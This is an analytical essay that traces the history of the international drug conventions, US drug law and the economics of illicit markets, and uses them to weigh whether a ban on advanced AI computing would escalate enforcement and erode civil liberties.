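# Drug prohibition as a precedent for a ban on advanced computing: enforcement, civil liberties and supply

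## The drug conventions and the argument drawn from them

Drug prohibition is the ban on producing, selling or possessing listed drugs outside medicine and science. It rests internationally on three United Nations treaties, from 1961, 1971 and 1988, and almost every state belongs to all three. National laws put the treaties into effect, and penalties vary greatly between countries.

Some people who expect very capable AI systems to be dangerous propose international limits on the computing power needed to build them, up to an outright ban. Critics reply that governments have already tried a worldwide ban on something many people want, in the case of drugs, and that it led to smuggling, then to harsher policing to stop it, and then to police powers that outlasted their purpose. Judging that reply requires starting with the drug treaties, which devote more of their text to a legal trade than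 the word "prohibition" suggests.

### What the three conventions require

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) covers opium, coca, cannabis and drugs made from them, such as morphine, heroin and cocaine, along with synthetic opioids such as methadone. States that join it must limit production, trade, use and possession to medical and scientific purposes. Yet the preamble describes medical use as "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering". Boister's 2023 introductory note for the UN, also titled *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, finds that most of the convention's provisions regulate farming, manufacture and commerce.

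In rough outline, each government in the licensed system estimates how much of a drug such as morphine its hospitals and laboratories will need in the coming year, and sends the figure to a board in Vienna. The total the country manufactures and imports must then stay under a ceiling based on that estimate, and any excess comes off the next year's allowance. Manufacturers and wholesalers need licences, and patients need prescriptions. An exporting government authorises a shipment only once it has a certificate from the importing government.

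The *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) extends control to amphetamines, barbiturates, LSD and similar drugs. It sorts them into four schedules according to how strictly states must control them. For the strictest schedule, governments must forbid everything except scientific work and very limited medical use in establishments that they run or approve. They control drugs in the other three through licences and prescriptions. Boister considers this treaty much less rigorous than its predecessor, mainly because states with large pharmaceutical industries bargained hard. States with large chip industries could do the same in negotiations over a computing ban.

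A third treaty, the Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances (United Nations, 1988), requires parties to make it a crime to produce, transport or sell drugs outside the licensed system, to supply equipment or chemicals knowing that they will be used to make drugs illegally, and to launder the proceeds. Parties must also criminalise possession for personal consumption, but only as far as their constitutional principles and the basic concepts of their legal systems allow. The treaty defines the drug offences as acts contrary to the two earlier conventions, so a licensed pharmacist who follows the rules commits none of them. All three treaties thus presuppose a legal medical trade in the substances they otherwise ban.

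### Who decides and who enforces

Four bodies have a role in the system. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 53 member states are elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council, sets policy and decides which substances go on which schedule. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives it scientific advice. The International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of thirteen independent experts, runs the system of estimates and monitors how governments apply the treaties. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) advises governments, publishes the annual *World Drug Report* and tracks new drugs.

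In March 2026 the Commission followed its usual sequence in adding three substances to the schedules. A WHO expert committee first reviewed the evidence on two synthetic opioids called nitazenes, which doctors had linked to overdoses, and on one synthetic cannabinoid. The Commission accepted the committee's recommendations, and countries must now apply the treaty controls to all three substances (WHO, 2026). UNODC's early-warning service announced the decision in *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026), using the abbreviation for new psychoactive substances. Under the 1971 convention WHO's assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission may also weigh economic, social and legal factors, so it can leave a drug off the schedules even when WHO considers it dangerous.

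None of these bodies can search a warehouse or arrest a dealer. UNODC's page *International Narcotics Control Board (INCB)* calls the Board an "independent and quasi-judicial monitoring body", which suggests more power than the Board has. The Board can demand explanations, publish its findings and recommend that other states stop trading drugs with an offender. It cannot impose an embargo, because delegates in 1961 refused to give it that power. Under what Boister calls indirect control, international bodies supervise governments, and governments deal with growers, dealers and users. The 1988 convention leaves prosecution and punishment to domestic law, so national legislatures, courts and police forces are responsible for every drug raid, wiretap and prison sentence.

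Indirect control leaves room for both mild and very harsh enforcement. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report from a network that campaigns for drug policy reform, says that the United States came to the March session after months of military strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. American delegates invited other countries to join this approach, and only China and Brazil condemned it. IDPC considers the strikes illegal. The Commission did not order them and had no means of stopping them. At the same session, UNODC faced a funding emergency, and cuts across the UN forced delegates to work only in English for one whole day.

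Governments disagree about whether the system works. The Board claims that collective action has played a vital role in lessening the harms of illicit drugs, as the UN Information Service reported in *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). But the Board helps to run the system, and testing its claim would require a comparison with what would have happened without the treaties. The Commission has set up a panel of 19 experts to advise on the system's future. Member states should discuss the panel's recommendations in 2027, according to *Commission on Narcotic Drugs*, a briefing from the Economic and Social Council.

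### Four measures of escalation

Critics who say that prohibition escalates can mean several things, and four measures can distinguish them. A country can rise on one measure while it falls on another.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs can schedule a new drug without renegotiating a treaty, so the ban's coverage can grow by routine decision, as it did in March 2026. The ban can also cover raw materials. WHO's experts acknowledged that chewing coca leaf and drinking coca tea do not appear to pose significant public health risks, but they advised keeping the leaf in Schedule I of the 1961 convention because turning it into cocaine is easy and profitable. A limit on AI chips would be similar, since the chip itself is harmless and the worry is what somebody could make with it.

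Another is penalty and force, meaning the length of sentences, the property courts confiscate, and the means police and armed forces use, from ordinary arrests to missiles.

A separate measure of escalation is who the authorities monitor. Under a licensing system, they monitor factories, wholesalers and pharmacies, which know about it and agreed to it when they took the licence. Monitoring escalates when it spreads to people who hold no licence and are under no suspicion.

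The last question is whether powers persist. Most laws have no end date, so permanence alone proves little. The relevant cases are powers that a government took for one purpose or emergency and then kept or turned to other uses. The 1961 convention's duty to confine drugs to medicine and science has no end date. Its deadlines applied to the exceptions, and Boister notes that states could tolerate opium smoking for 15 years and coca chewing for 25.

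The March 2026 session shows that the measures can move in different directions. Coverage grew by three substances, and the United States pressed for more force. But the Commission adopted a resolution that, by IDPC's account, twice refers favourably to harm reduction (services that make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop), with only Argentina and the United States voting against.

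### What a ban on advanced computing could mean

Compute is the computing power for training or running AI systems. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of these steps in parallel. A training run is the long calculation in which developers feed data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. For the most capable models, known as frontier models, a run uses thousands of AI chips for weeks or months.

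The simplest ban would cap training runs at a compute threshold above which nobody may train, or may train only with a licence. To enforce a cap, governments need to know where the chips are. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, addresses this need. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the rules. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt the work.

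Limits on private holdings would go further. Plan A leaves existing laptops and phones alone because it estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. But if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level, the plan contemplates tradable limits on output, or a redesign of consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. So even a scheme that begins with factories and data centres provides for wider coverage. Critics will see this as the first step on the path that drug law took, though defenders can call it foresight because the plan states the trigger in advance.

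A research ban would forbid work on better training methods. The argument for one is that algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After five years, a developer could reach today's forbidden capability with one thirty-second of today's compute threshold. To prevent this, a government would have to slow the research or keep lowering the threshold towards hardware that small firms and eventually individuals own. Slowing the research would mean monitoring what scientists write and try out, which is very different from inspecting a factory. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their methods.

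### The argument in four premises

Put as carefully as its critics could wish, the argument from drug prohibition runs:

1. A ban on a widely wanted good leaks.
2. Leaks lead governments to take wider powers.
3. Those powers persist and spread to other uses.
4. Advanced computing resembles drugs in the respects that matter.

These four premises together imply that a ban on advanced computing would probably leave behind a larger and more intrusive state. The argument is sound only if all four are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent.

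The premise that some banned goods will evade enforcement is the easiest to accept and also the easiest to overrate. Economic models of illegal markets, data on drug supply and studies of sudden enforcement shocks can show how much gets through and at what price. The amount matters differently for drugs and chips. A smuggler can sell a single kilogram of cocaine at a profit, but a handful of smuggled chips will not train a frontier model. The Astral Codex Ten essay puts the largest successful training run across scattered sites at only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. However, people who fear catastrophe from AI may regard even one successful evasion as intolerable, a standard drug enforcers have never had to meet.

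It is harder to establish whether leaks *cause* the growth in powers. Treaties and statutes show when the powers grew, but the timing fits more than one explanation. Police forces may have wanted the powers for their own reasons, especially where they could keep the property they seized. Studies of forfeiture and of military equipment for police are relevant to that possibility. If money drove the growth, a ban that offered the police no money might not lead to the same growth.

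Court rulings and surveillance records are the best evidence on whether drug-enforcement powers persist, since they show whether those powers were later used in other kinds of cases. Comparisons between countries are also relevant, because if some governments gave up such powers while remaining in the same treaties, then legislatures choose whether to keep them.

The two sides disagree most about how closely a ban on advanced computing would resemble drug prohibition. The same essay concedes that cocaine bans led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and Mexican drug cartels. It then points to Xanax, a tranquilliser that American law also controls. Xanax factories register and submit to inspection, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A month's supply costs about $14, and the main complaints are about paperwork and occasional shortages.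 The essay argues that chip factories should be even easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

This is a good reply to the claim that every licensing scheme ends in a police state. It is weaker against the argument from prohibition, because pharmacies serve only the demand that the law permits, and the raids are aimed at the rest. A compute ceiling would also leave some demand unmet, from developers who want to train above it. How many of them there would be, and what they could do about it, matters more than how well registered firms are treated.

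### What one precedent can show

If drug prohibition did escalate on all four measures, that proves a ban can escalate this way, but it is only weak evidence of how often bans do. Someone with no idea what share of such bans escalate might treat every share from zero to one as equally likely. If they then examine one ban, picked at random, and find that it escalated, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a new distribution with density 2*p* at each share *p*. The average estimate rises from one half to two thirds, but the central 95 per cent of the probability still stretches from about 16 per cent to about 99 per cent.

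Even that is generous, because critics cite drug prohibition for its notoriety rather than picking it at random. If they went looking for a ban that had escalated, they would have found one whether such bans are common or rare, so finding it should hardly change the estimate of how often bans escalate. A fair sample would have to include the bans that nobody mentions because little happened.

More than 180 states apply the same drug treaties in different ways, which helps to separate the effect of a ban from the effect of how a government enforces it. These states are not independent trials, because traffickers move between countries and a crackdown in one can push trafficking into its neighbours. The evidence also all concerns drugs rather than computing.

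We can still learn a good deal from a single case if we can see what caused the outcome. If escalation happened because street prices rewarded smugglers, or because police budgets grew with each seizure, we can ask whether a ban on advanced computing would create the same rewards, and for whom.

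## What the treaties and statutes show

Escalation is easiest to look for in the legal texts, because anyone can check their dates and wording. The texts bear on two of the critics' premises: that leaks lead governments to take wider powers, and that those powers then persist. The treaties began in 1912 as rules for a trade and by 1988 had become largely instructions for policing. American criminal law grew much harsher over the same period. But governments have also repealed drug laws and shortened sentences, and one left a treaty to rejoin it on better terms.

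### From trade rules to criminal offences

Twelve governments drew up the first international drug treaty at The Hague in January 1912. The English text, in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers* (1921), mostly sets administrative rules. Article 9 required governments to confine morphine and cocaine to "medical and legitimate purposes". Article 10 committed them to use their "best endeavours" to license factories and dealers and make them record what they sold. Governments also promised the "gradual and effective suppression" of opium prepared for smoking, at a pace suited to each country. They agreed only to "examine the possibility" of making illegal possession a crime.

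Many governments joined the opium convention for reasons that had little to do with smuggling. Under article 295 of the Treaty of Versailles, a country that ratified the peace with Germany also ratified the convention.

A further convention in 1925 added cannabis under the name "Indian hemp", which the text published by the United Nations (1948) defines as the dried flowering or fruiting tops of the female plant. The convention also set up a board to collect trade statistics and required exporters to have a certificate from the importing country. European factories in the 1920s could still lawfully make far more morphine and heroin than medicine needed, and smugglers took the surplus. The 1931 convention therefore limited each country's stocks, whether made at home or imported, to an estimate of its medical and scientific needs. In this case smuggling did lead to wider powers, though mainly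 over licensed manufacturers.

As Boister explains, the treaties of this period aimed mainly to regulate legal supply. The 1936 convention was the first to focus on crime, and required its parties to punish traffickers severely and provide for their extradition. The United States had wanted it to cover cultivation and non-medical use as well. When other governments refused, the Americans declined to sign, and few countries joined the convention.

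### New drugs and the compromise of 1961

A ban on named substances gives chemists a reason to make unnamed ones. The 1912 treaty's drafters foresaw this, and in Article 14 they extended its rules to any new derivative of morphine or cocaine that research showed to be "liable to similar abuse and productive of like ill-effects". But the treaty gave nobody the authority to decide when a derivative met that test.

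By 1948, chemists were producing synthetic drugs that fell outside the 1931 treaty, so governments signed a protocol that year authorising a WHO committee to add any substance "capable of producing addiction or of conversion into a product capable of producing addiction". This allowed an international body to apply the principle of similarity for the first time, 36 years after it was introduced.

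The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) moved this decision to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. Article 4 requires governments to limit the use and possession of drugs, as well as trade in them, to medical and scientific purposes. Article 36 requires governments to make eighteen acts punishable, from cultivation to exportation, and recommends imprisonment for serious offences. The list includes possession but not use, and the article makes each government's duty subject to its "constitutional limitations".

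Article 39 lets any government adopt controls "more strict or severe" than the treaty requires, but the treaty allows milder ones only through particular exceptions and reservations. The 1988 convention does the same. The treaties therefore set a minimum and leave the maximum to each country, which is the closest their wording comes to a ratchet.

The 1961 convention was milder than a protocol that some governments agreed to in 1953. The protocol would have limited opium exports to seven producing countries and let an international board impose trade embargoes. Boister notes its reputation as the "high tide" of restrictive control. The main producers would not support it, and the 1961 conference dropped both the limit on exporting countries and the embargo power. Delegates also softened the penal articles, which were modelled on the 1936 treaty and clashed with many countries' legal systems.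 The United States was so dissatisfied that in 1962 it cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the new convention.

The 1971 convention then covered amphetamines and similar drugs, but with weaker controls. Governments do not have to file estimates of how much they need, and the treaty does not limit the cultivation of plants that yield these drugs. The convention also provided for the treatment and rehabilitation of users. A 1972 protocol added similar provisions to the 1961 convention, allowing governments to offer drug users treatment "as an alternative to conviction or punishment". It also made traffickers easier to extradite.

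### The 1988 convention

Critics can find their best textual evidence in the preamble to the 1988 United Nations convention. It cites the "steadily increasing inroads" that trafficking was making into society, and attributes a rise in clandestine manufacture to the easy availability of precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. The governments that signed the convention therefore gave leakage as their own reason for taking new powers.

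The treaties became stricter on possession between 1912 and 1988. In 1912 governments promised to consider making it a crime. In 1961 they listed it as a punishable act, though lawyers disputed whether this included a user's own supply. The 1988 treaty resolved that dispute by explicitly including possession "for personal consumption", subject to the constitutional exception already described.

Article 5 requires governments to be able to trace, freeze and confiscate the proceeds of drug crime, even when the owner has mixed them with lawful earnings. Courts or other authorities must be able to demand bank records, whatever a country's rules on bank secrecy. Each government "may consider" reversing the burden of proof for suspect property, though not for guilt, so that owners would have to show it came from a lawful source. When the treaty was adopted, US forfeiture laws already let police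 keep much of what they seized.

Other articles extend monitoring. Article 11 tells governments to allow controlled deliveries between countries where their legal principles permit. In a controlled delivery, police knowingly let a shipment travel on, sometimes after replacing the drugs, to find out who collects it. Article 18 asks governments to search cargo in free ports and, "when appropriate", passengers and their baggage. Article 19 covers the detection of drugs in the post. Some of these measures affect people who hold no licence and are not suspected of a crime.

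Article 12 requires manufacturers, traders and retailers of precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs, to report suspicious orders, even though many of these chemicals have ordinary commercial uses. Governments may also license the firms and stop them from stocking more than normal business requires. Before recommending a chemical for the list, the International Narcotics Control Board must consider "the extent, importance and diversity of the licit use", and the Commission needs a two-thirds majority to add it. Negotiators of a chip agreement could borrow both safeguards, since AI chips also have many legal uses.

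The convention limits some of the powers it creates. A government that obtains evidence from abroad may not use it in a different investigation without the sender's consent, which directly but narrowly restricts the use of these powers for new purposes. Campaigns against drug crops must respect human rights and take account of traditional lawful uses. One government may not take over police functions on another's territory.

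### American criminal law

The Harrison Act of 1914, the first broad federal narcotics law in the United States, was written as a tax. Importers, manufacturers and sellers of opium and coca products had to register, pay a small annual fee and keep records. Violators faced up to five years in prison. The act let a doctor supply the drugs "in the course of his professional practice only", and officials took those words to forbid keeping an addict on a steady dose. By 1919, when the Supreme Court agreed, the registration scheme had become a ban for people who were already addicted, though the statute had not changed.

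Congress later added mandatory minimum sentences, which a judge cannot go below. The Boggs Act of 1951 set them at two years for a first drug offence, five for a second and ten for a third. In 1956 the Narcotic Control Act raised the minimum for a first sale to five years and allowed juries to impose the death penalty on an adult who sold heroin to a minor.

The Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act of 1970 repealed nearly all the mandatory minimums and reduced first-time possession for personal use to a misdemeanour, with at most a year in prison. But it also created the five schedules still in use, which brought more drugs and more of the firms handling them into a single registration system, and it let judges authorise federal drug agents to enter homes without knocking. Congress repealed that power in 1974, after agents had terrorised innocent families in mistaken raids,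 although no-knock raids continued on other legal grounds.

Congress brought back mandatory minimum sentences in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of October 1986. The basketball player Len Bias had died in June after taking cocaine, and elections were due in November. The Act set a minimum of five years for trafficking 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine, and ten years for ten times those amounts.

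Another part of the Act, usually called the Federal Analogue Act, lets prosecutors treat an unlisted chemical as a Schedule I drug. The chemical must be substantially similar to a listed one in structure and in its actual or claimed effect, and the seller must intend people to consume it. Under the treaties, expert committees judge similarity before anyone faces a charge, while under the American law a jury may have to judge it after the sale.

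The 1986 Act also required the president to certify each year whether major drug-producing and transit countries were cooperating fully with the United States or taking adequate steps of their own. A country that did neither could lose most American aid and face a US vote against its development loans. In 2002 Congress reversed the presumption, so countries now keep their aid unless the president finds that they have "failed demonstrably".

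Two later laws reduced the penalties. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the amount of crack that triggers a five-year minimum sentence from 5 grams to 28, so a first offender who sold 20 grams no longer faced a mandatory minimum. It also abolished the mandatory minimum for simple possession of crack. The First Step Act of 2018 let prisoners sentenced under the old crack thresholds ask for shorter terms. It also cut the minimum for large-scale traffickers from 20 years to 15 for those with one serious earlier conviction, and from life to 25 years for those with two.

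In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to place a whole class of chemical relatives of fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, in Schedule I for two years. The class includes chemicals that nobody has yet made or tested. Congress repeatedly extended the measure, then made it permanent in July 2025 through the HALT Fentanyl Act, with minimum sentences of five years for trafficking 10 grams and ten years for 100 grams. The Act gives critics a strong example of a temporary power becoming permanent, although it also made it easier for scientists to get permission to study Schedule I drugs.

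### Bolivia, the coca leaf and cannabis

Bolivia eventually loosened its own obligations under the 1961 convention. It first proposed, in 2009, deleting the duty to abolish coca chewing, but the United States and several other parties rejected the amendment. Under article 47, a single rejection within eighteen months stops an amendment from taking effect automatically.

So Bolivia gave notice of withdrawal at the end of June 2011, just before the 1 July deadline in article 46 for leaving the following January. It then applied to rejoin with a reservation that would allow traditional coca use on its territory. Under article 50, such a reservation stands unless a third of the parties object within a year, which would have taken about sixty governments. Fifteen objected, and Bolivia rejoined in early 2013. After about a year outside the treaty, it had escaped one part of the ban, but the rule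 stayed the same for everyone else.

Bolivia next tried to change the rule. In 2023 it asked WHO for the review that advised keeping coca leaf in Schedule I. The experts' reason was that the leaf is easily converted into cocaine, which is essentially the conversion test of 1948. Article 3 lets the Commission remove a drug only "in accordance with the recommendation" of WHO, so for now it cannot remove the leaf.

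The rules on cannabis have loosened more. In December 2020 the Commission voted by 27 to 25 to take it out of Schedule IV, the group for especially dangerous drugs, though it remains in Schedule I. National laws have gone much further. Uruguay legalised cannabis in 2013 and Canada in 2018, and Germany has allowed adults to possess and grow limited amounts since 2024. About half of the American states permit adults to use it, though federal law still forbids this. These governments have departed from the treaty without amending it, and the Board regards legal recreational sales as a breach of Article 4.

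### Is the record one-way?

The table scores each change on the four measures of escalation. "Up" means the text widened coverage, increased penalties or force, extended monitoring, or made a temporary power lasting. "Down" means the reverse, including the repeal of a power. A dash means little or no change.

| Change | Coverage | Penalties and force | Monitoring | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
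| 1912 convention | up | – | up | – |
| 1925 convention | up | – | up | – |
| 1931 convention | up | – | up | – |
| 1936 convention | – | up | – | – |
| 1948 protocol | up | – | – | – |
| 1961 convention | up | mixed | up | – |
| 1971 convention and 1972 protocol | up | mixed | up | – |
| 1988 convention | up | up | up | – |
| Bolivia's re-entry, 2013 | down | – | – | – |
| Cannabis leaves Schedule IV, 2020 | down | – | – | – |
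| US Harrison Act, 1914 | up | up | up | – |
| US penalties, 1951 and 1956 | – | up | – | – |
| US drug control act, 1970 | up | mixed | up | down |
| US no-knock repeal, 1974 | – | down | – | down |
| US Anti-Drug Abuse Act, 1986 | up | up | – | – |
| US Fair Sentencing Act, 2010 | – | down | – | down |
| US First Step Act, 2018 | – | down | – | – |
| US HALT Fentanyl Act, 2025 | up | up | – | up |
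| Cannabis legalisation, since 2012 | down | down | mixed | down |

Drug laws have been both tightened and loosened, and American penalties show this most clearly. They rose until 1956, fell in 1970, rose in 1986, fell in 2010 and 2018, and rose again for one class of drugs in 2025. The changes of 1970 and 1974 are evidence against the claim that governments never give back powers taken against drugs. Reversal can be slow, however, as the minimum sentences of 1951 lasted 19 years and the crack thresholds of 1986 lasted 24.

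Eleven entries widened coverage and three narrowed it. All three concern coca or cannabis, two plants with many users and long traditions of use. No entry clearly reduced monitoring. Legalising cannabis had a mixed effect, because it removed a reason for police to search users but put growers and shops under inspection. The counts are crude, since every entry counts equally even though the 1988 convention matters far more than a change to one schedule, and a different choice of laws would give different totals. Still, the counts for coverage and monitoring tend to support a modest version of the critics' claim, that drug bans expand more easily than they contract.

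The text of a treaty or statute shows that a power exists, but it is a poor guide to how much officials use it. The federal government never executed anyone under the death penalty provision of 1956, while officials did far more with the Harrison Act than its wording suggested. The use of force can also grow without new treaty text. Article 17 of the 1988 convention provides for boarding suspect ships with the consent of the state whose flag they fly, and it requires "due account of the need not to endanger the safety of life at sea". The recent American strikes on boats are not based on that wording.

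The texts are even weaker evidence of why governments acted. The 1931 limits fit the theory that governments take new powers when drugs leak past existing controls, and so does the 1948 protocol, if new synthetic drugs count as a leak. The American law of 1986 owed at least as much to a celebrity's death and an approaching election as to any leak. Congress made the fentanyl measure permanent in 2025, after overdose deaths had fallen by about a quarter in the previous year. The statute doesn't show whether legislators thought the measure was working, or whether voting to relax it may have been politically dangerous regardless of the figures.

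### Resolution 68/6 and the expert panel

The treaties are now under review. In March 2025 the Commission adopted Colombia's resolution 68/6 by 30 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions. Argentina, Russia and the United States voted against it. The resolution created a panel of 19 independent experts, whose membership the Commission confirmed a year later.

The Commission chose ten of the experts, the UN Secretary-General five, the Board three and WHO one, according to UNODC. Allan Rock of Canada and Natalie Yu-Lin Morris-Sharma of Singapore co-chair the panel. Its mandate is to recommend ways of "enhancing the implementation" of the drug treaties and other relevant international obligations. That wording could support stricter enforcement as easily as reform. IDPC's *The CND independent expert panel on drugs* is more hopeful and calls the review a historic opportunity for reforms that advance human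 rights.

The panel has not yet made its recommendations. In October 2026 it was still inviting written evidence, with a deadline of 15 November, and its work will inform the Commission's wider review of drug policy in 2029. If the experts propose changing a treaty, article 47 of the 1961 convention will be an obstacle. A single government can block an automatic amendment, whether it tightens or loosens the ban, and the Economic and Social Council must then decide whether to call a conference.

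## What economic models predict

Economists have modeled how a banned good keeps reaching buyers and why officials then ask for more powers, which are the two steps in the critics' argument. The models of leakage are detailed enough to produce numerical estimates, but those of the political response are cruder and harder to test.

### Risks and prices

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the standard account of illegal drug prices in their 1986 article "Risks and Prices". They assumed that dealers seek profit and pass the costs of enforcement on to buyers. The price of an illegal good is then its production cost plus a risk premium at each stage on the way to market. The premium covers the loss of seized goods and compensates sellers for the danger of prison, injury or death. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) compares this compensation to the extra wages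 of miners and deep-sea divers.

The cost of seizures is the easiest part to calculate. If the authorities seize a share *s* of all shipments, traffickers must buy 1/(1−*s*) kilograms for every kilogram that arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that cocaine costs $2,000 a kilogram at export and $100,000 at retail, and that the authorities raise the seized share from 20 to 40 per cent. Traffickers must then buy 1.67 kilograms for each kilogram landed, up from 1.25. The extra cocaine costs about $833, which is under 1 per cent of the retail price, so users would hardly notice the change.

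This calculation leaves out other costs, such as the boats and aircraft traffickers lose and the higher pay couriers will want if they see twice as many colleagues arrested. Cocaine also costs more to replace when it is seized closer to the street. Caulkins and Reuter put the price of a pure kilogram at about $2,400 when it leaves Colombia, $19,000 in Los Angeles and $122,000 on the street. If police doubled the seized share in the same way among Los Angeles wholesalers, replacing the cocaine would add about $7,900 a kilogram.

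Compensation for risk adds much more to the retail price of cocaine than seizures do. Caulkins and Reuter attribute 24 per cent of the 1990 price to the risk of prison and 33 per cent to the risk of violence, compared with 8 to 11 per cent for seized drugs and other assets. The figure for violence comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when drug markets there were near their peak, so it may be too high for other times and places.

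The model also explains why most of the price rise happens close to the user. In Caulkins and Reuter's hypothetical case, a smuggler wants $5 million a year for the risk and moves 500 kilograms, which comes to $10 a gram. A street dealer wants only $50,000 but sells just half a kilogram, which comes to $100 a gram.

Economists disagree about how much a price rise at the border raises the retail price. Suppose heroin sells for $50,000 a kilogram at import and $500,000 at retail, and tougher interdiction raises the import price by half. If later dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the retail price rises by about 5 per cent. But if their costs grow with the value of what they handle, because valuable stock attracts thieves, the retail price could rise by 50 per cent. The price data are inconclusive, and Caulkins and Reuter suspect the actual effect is somewhere between the two. The $833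 in the cocaine example is therefore a minimum.

### Inelastic demand

A crackdown that reduces drug use can still enlarge the drug trade, measured in money. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 per cent. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, take about −0.5 as the central estimate for illegal drugs, though they warn that reliable data are scarce. If enforcement raises the price by 10 per cent, users then buy 5 per cent less. Total spending becomes 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 times what it was, a rise of 4.5 per cent. For small changes the rule is:

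percentage change in spending ≈ (1 + elasticity) × percentage change in price

Spending therefore rises whenever the elasticity is between 0 and −1, which economists call inelastic demand.

Becker and colleagues assume a competitive market, in which sellers' revenue just covers their costs, including pay for risk. If enforcement leads users to spend more, it therefore draws more labour and equipment into the trade, even as drug use falls. Dealers who escape arrest make large profits, which give them money for bribes and a motive to kill police officers and rivals. Critics can cite this as a mechanism for their second premise, because the violence and corruption that a crackdown produces can be used to justify the next one.

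The increase in dealers' revenue may fade as users adjust to higher prices. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study of opium in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 that estimated a price elasticity of demand of −0.48 in the short run and −1.38 in the long run. At the long-run figure, a 10 per cent price rise would cut spending by about 5 per cent. Dealers might earn more for some years before spending fell, and voters may not wait that long.

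Becker and colleagues also find that, with a demand elasticity of −0.5, a ban is worth enforcing only if the harm to others exceeds twice what users would pay, even if catching smugglers costs the government nothing. A gram that a user values at $100 would have to do more than $200 of damage. They generally prefer a tax, because legal firms that pay it can undercut smugglers as long as the police keep smuggling costly. People who expect catastrophe from AI would say that the harm from a forbidden training run easily exceeds twice its value to the developer. A tax would not satisfy them, since a rich developer could pay it and carry on.

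### Displacement

When a government destroys coca in one valley, the price of the leaf rises and farmers elsewhere plant more. Economists call this displacement. Traffickers can afford the higher price because coca accounts for little of what cocaine sells for. By Caulkins and Reuter's figures, the coca for a kilogram of cocaine costs about $800 at the farm. Paying new growers five times as much would add $3,200 to a product that sells for $122,000. Coca output fell in Peru from the mid-1990s and in Bolivia a few years later, but Colombian growers made up the difference until 2002.

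Users can also switch drugs. In 2016 Britain banned a wide range of new stimulants that shops had been selling as legal alternatives to older drugs. According to *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, a study of British deaths from 2007 to 2022, stimulant users then appear to have returned to cocaine, and coroners' cases involving cocaine rose sharply. Cocaine was also becoming purer and more plentiful across Europe in those years, so the ban may explain only part of the rise.

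### The potency claim

Prohibition may also change which drugs smugglers carry. Richard Cowan, who later ran a cannabis reform group, argued in a 1986 article about crack that "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become." He called this the iron law of prohibition. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) traces the dispute that followed.

Cowan reasons that a small package is easier to hide, so a smuggler wants to fit as many doses in it as possible. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug prohibition, connects this claim to the Alchian-Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed charge to two versions of a good makes the expensive one cheaper relative to the other. Suppose a litre of beer costs $2 and a litre of spirits, with eight times the alcohol, costs $16. If smuggling adds $10 to each, the prices become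 $12 and $26. A given amount of alcohol, which cost the same in either form before the ban, now costs less than a third as much in spirits as in beer.

American alcohol prohibition fits this prediction well. According to the Cato Institute, the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and the price of spirits by 270 per cent, while spirits and fortified wine grew from 40 per cent of consumption to almost 90 per cent. Drinkers returned to beer and ordinary wine after repeal, so the change is hard to attribute to a shift in taste.

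Opioids provide newer evidence. Fentanyl has largely replaced heroin in North America, and a researcher quoted by Undark estimated that all the illicit fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would fit in ten industrial barrels. Nitazenes, some stronger than fentanyl, returned to the illegal market in 2019. *A case of fatal intoxication with the novel synthetic opioid N-pyrrolidino protonitazene* notes that this followed new controls on fentanyl in the United States and China. But new nitazenes often fall outside existing drug laws, so sellers may have wanted them for their legal status as much as their strength.

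Keith Humphreys, a psychiatry professor at Stanford, told Undark that the iron law has "no empirical foundation". Cannabis grew stronger in American states that had legalised it, and drug companies lawfully introduced high-dose opioid painkillers in the 1990s. Fentanyl also appeals to traffickers because it is cheap to make and its production doesn't depend on the weather. Jonathan Caulkins points out that Mexican traffickers ship fentanyl as 120-milligram pills containing only about 2 milligrams of the drug. If they were much concerned about bulk, they would press the pills after crossing the border.

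A recent fentanyl shortage also counts against Cowan's wording. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026, suggests that a major disruption hit the trade in 2023. The researchers think Chinese controls on precursor chemicals probably caused it, and they found that fentanyl became weaker as well as scarcer, according to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026).

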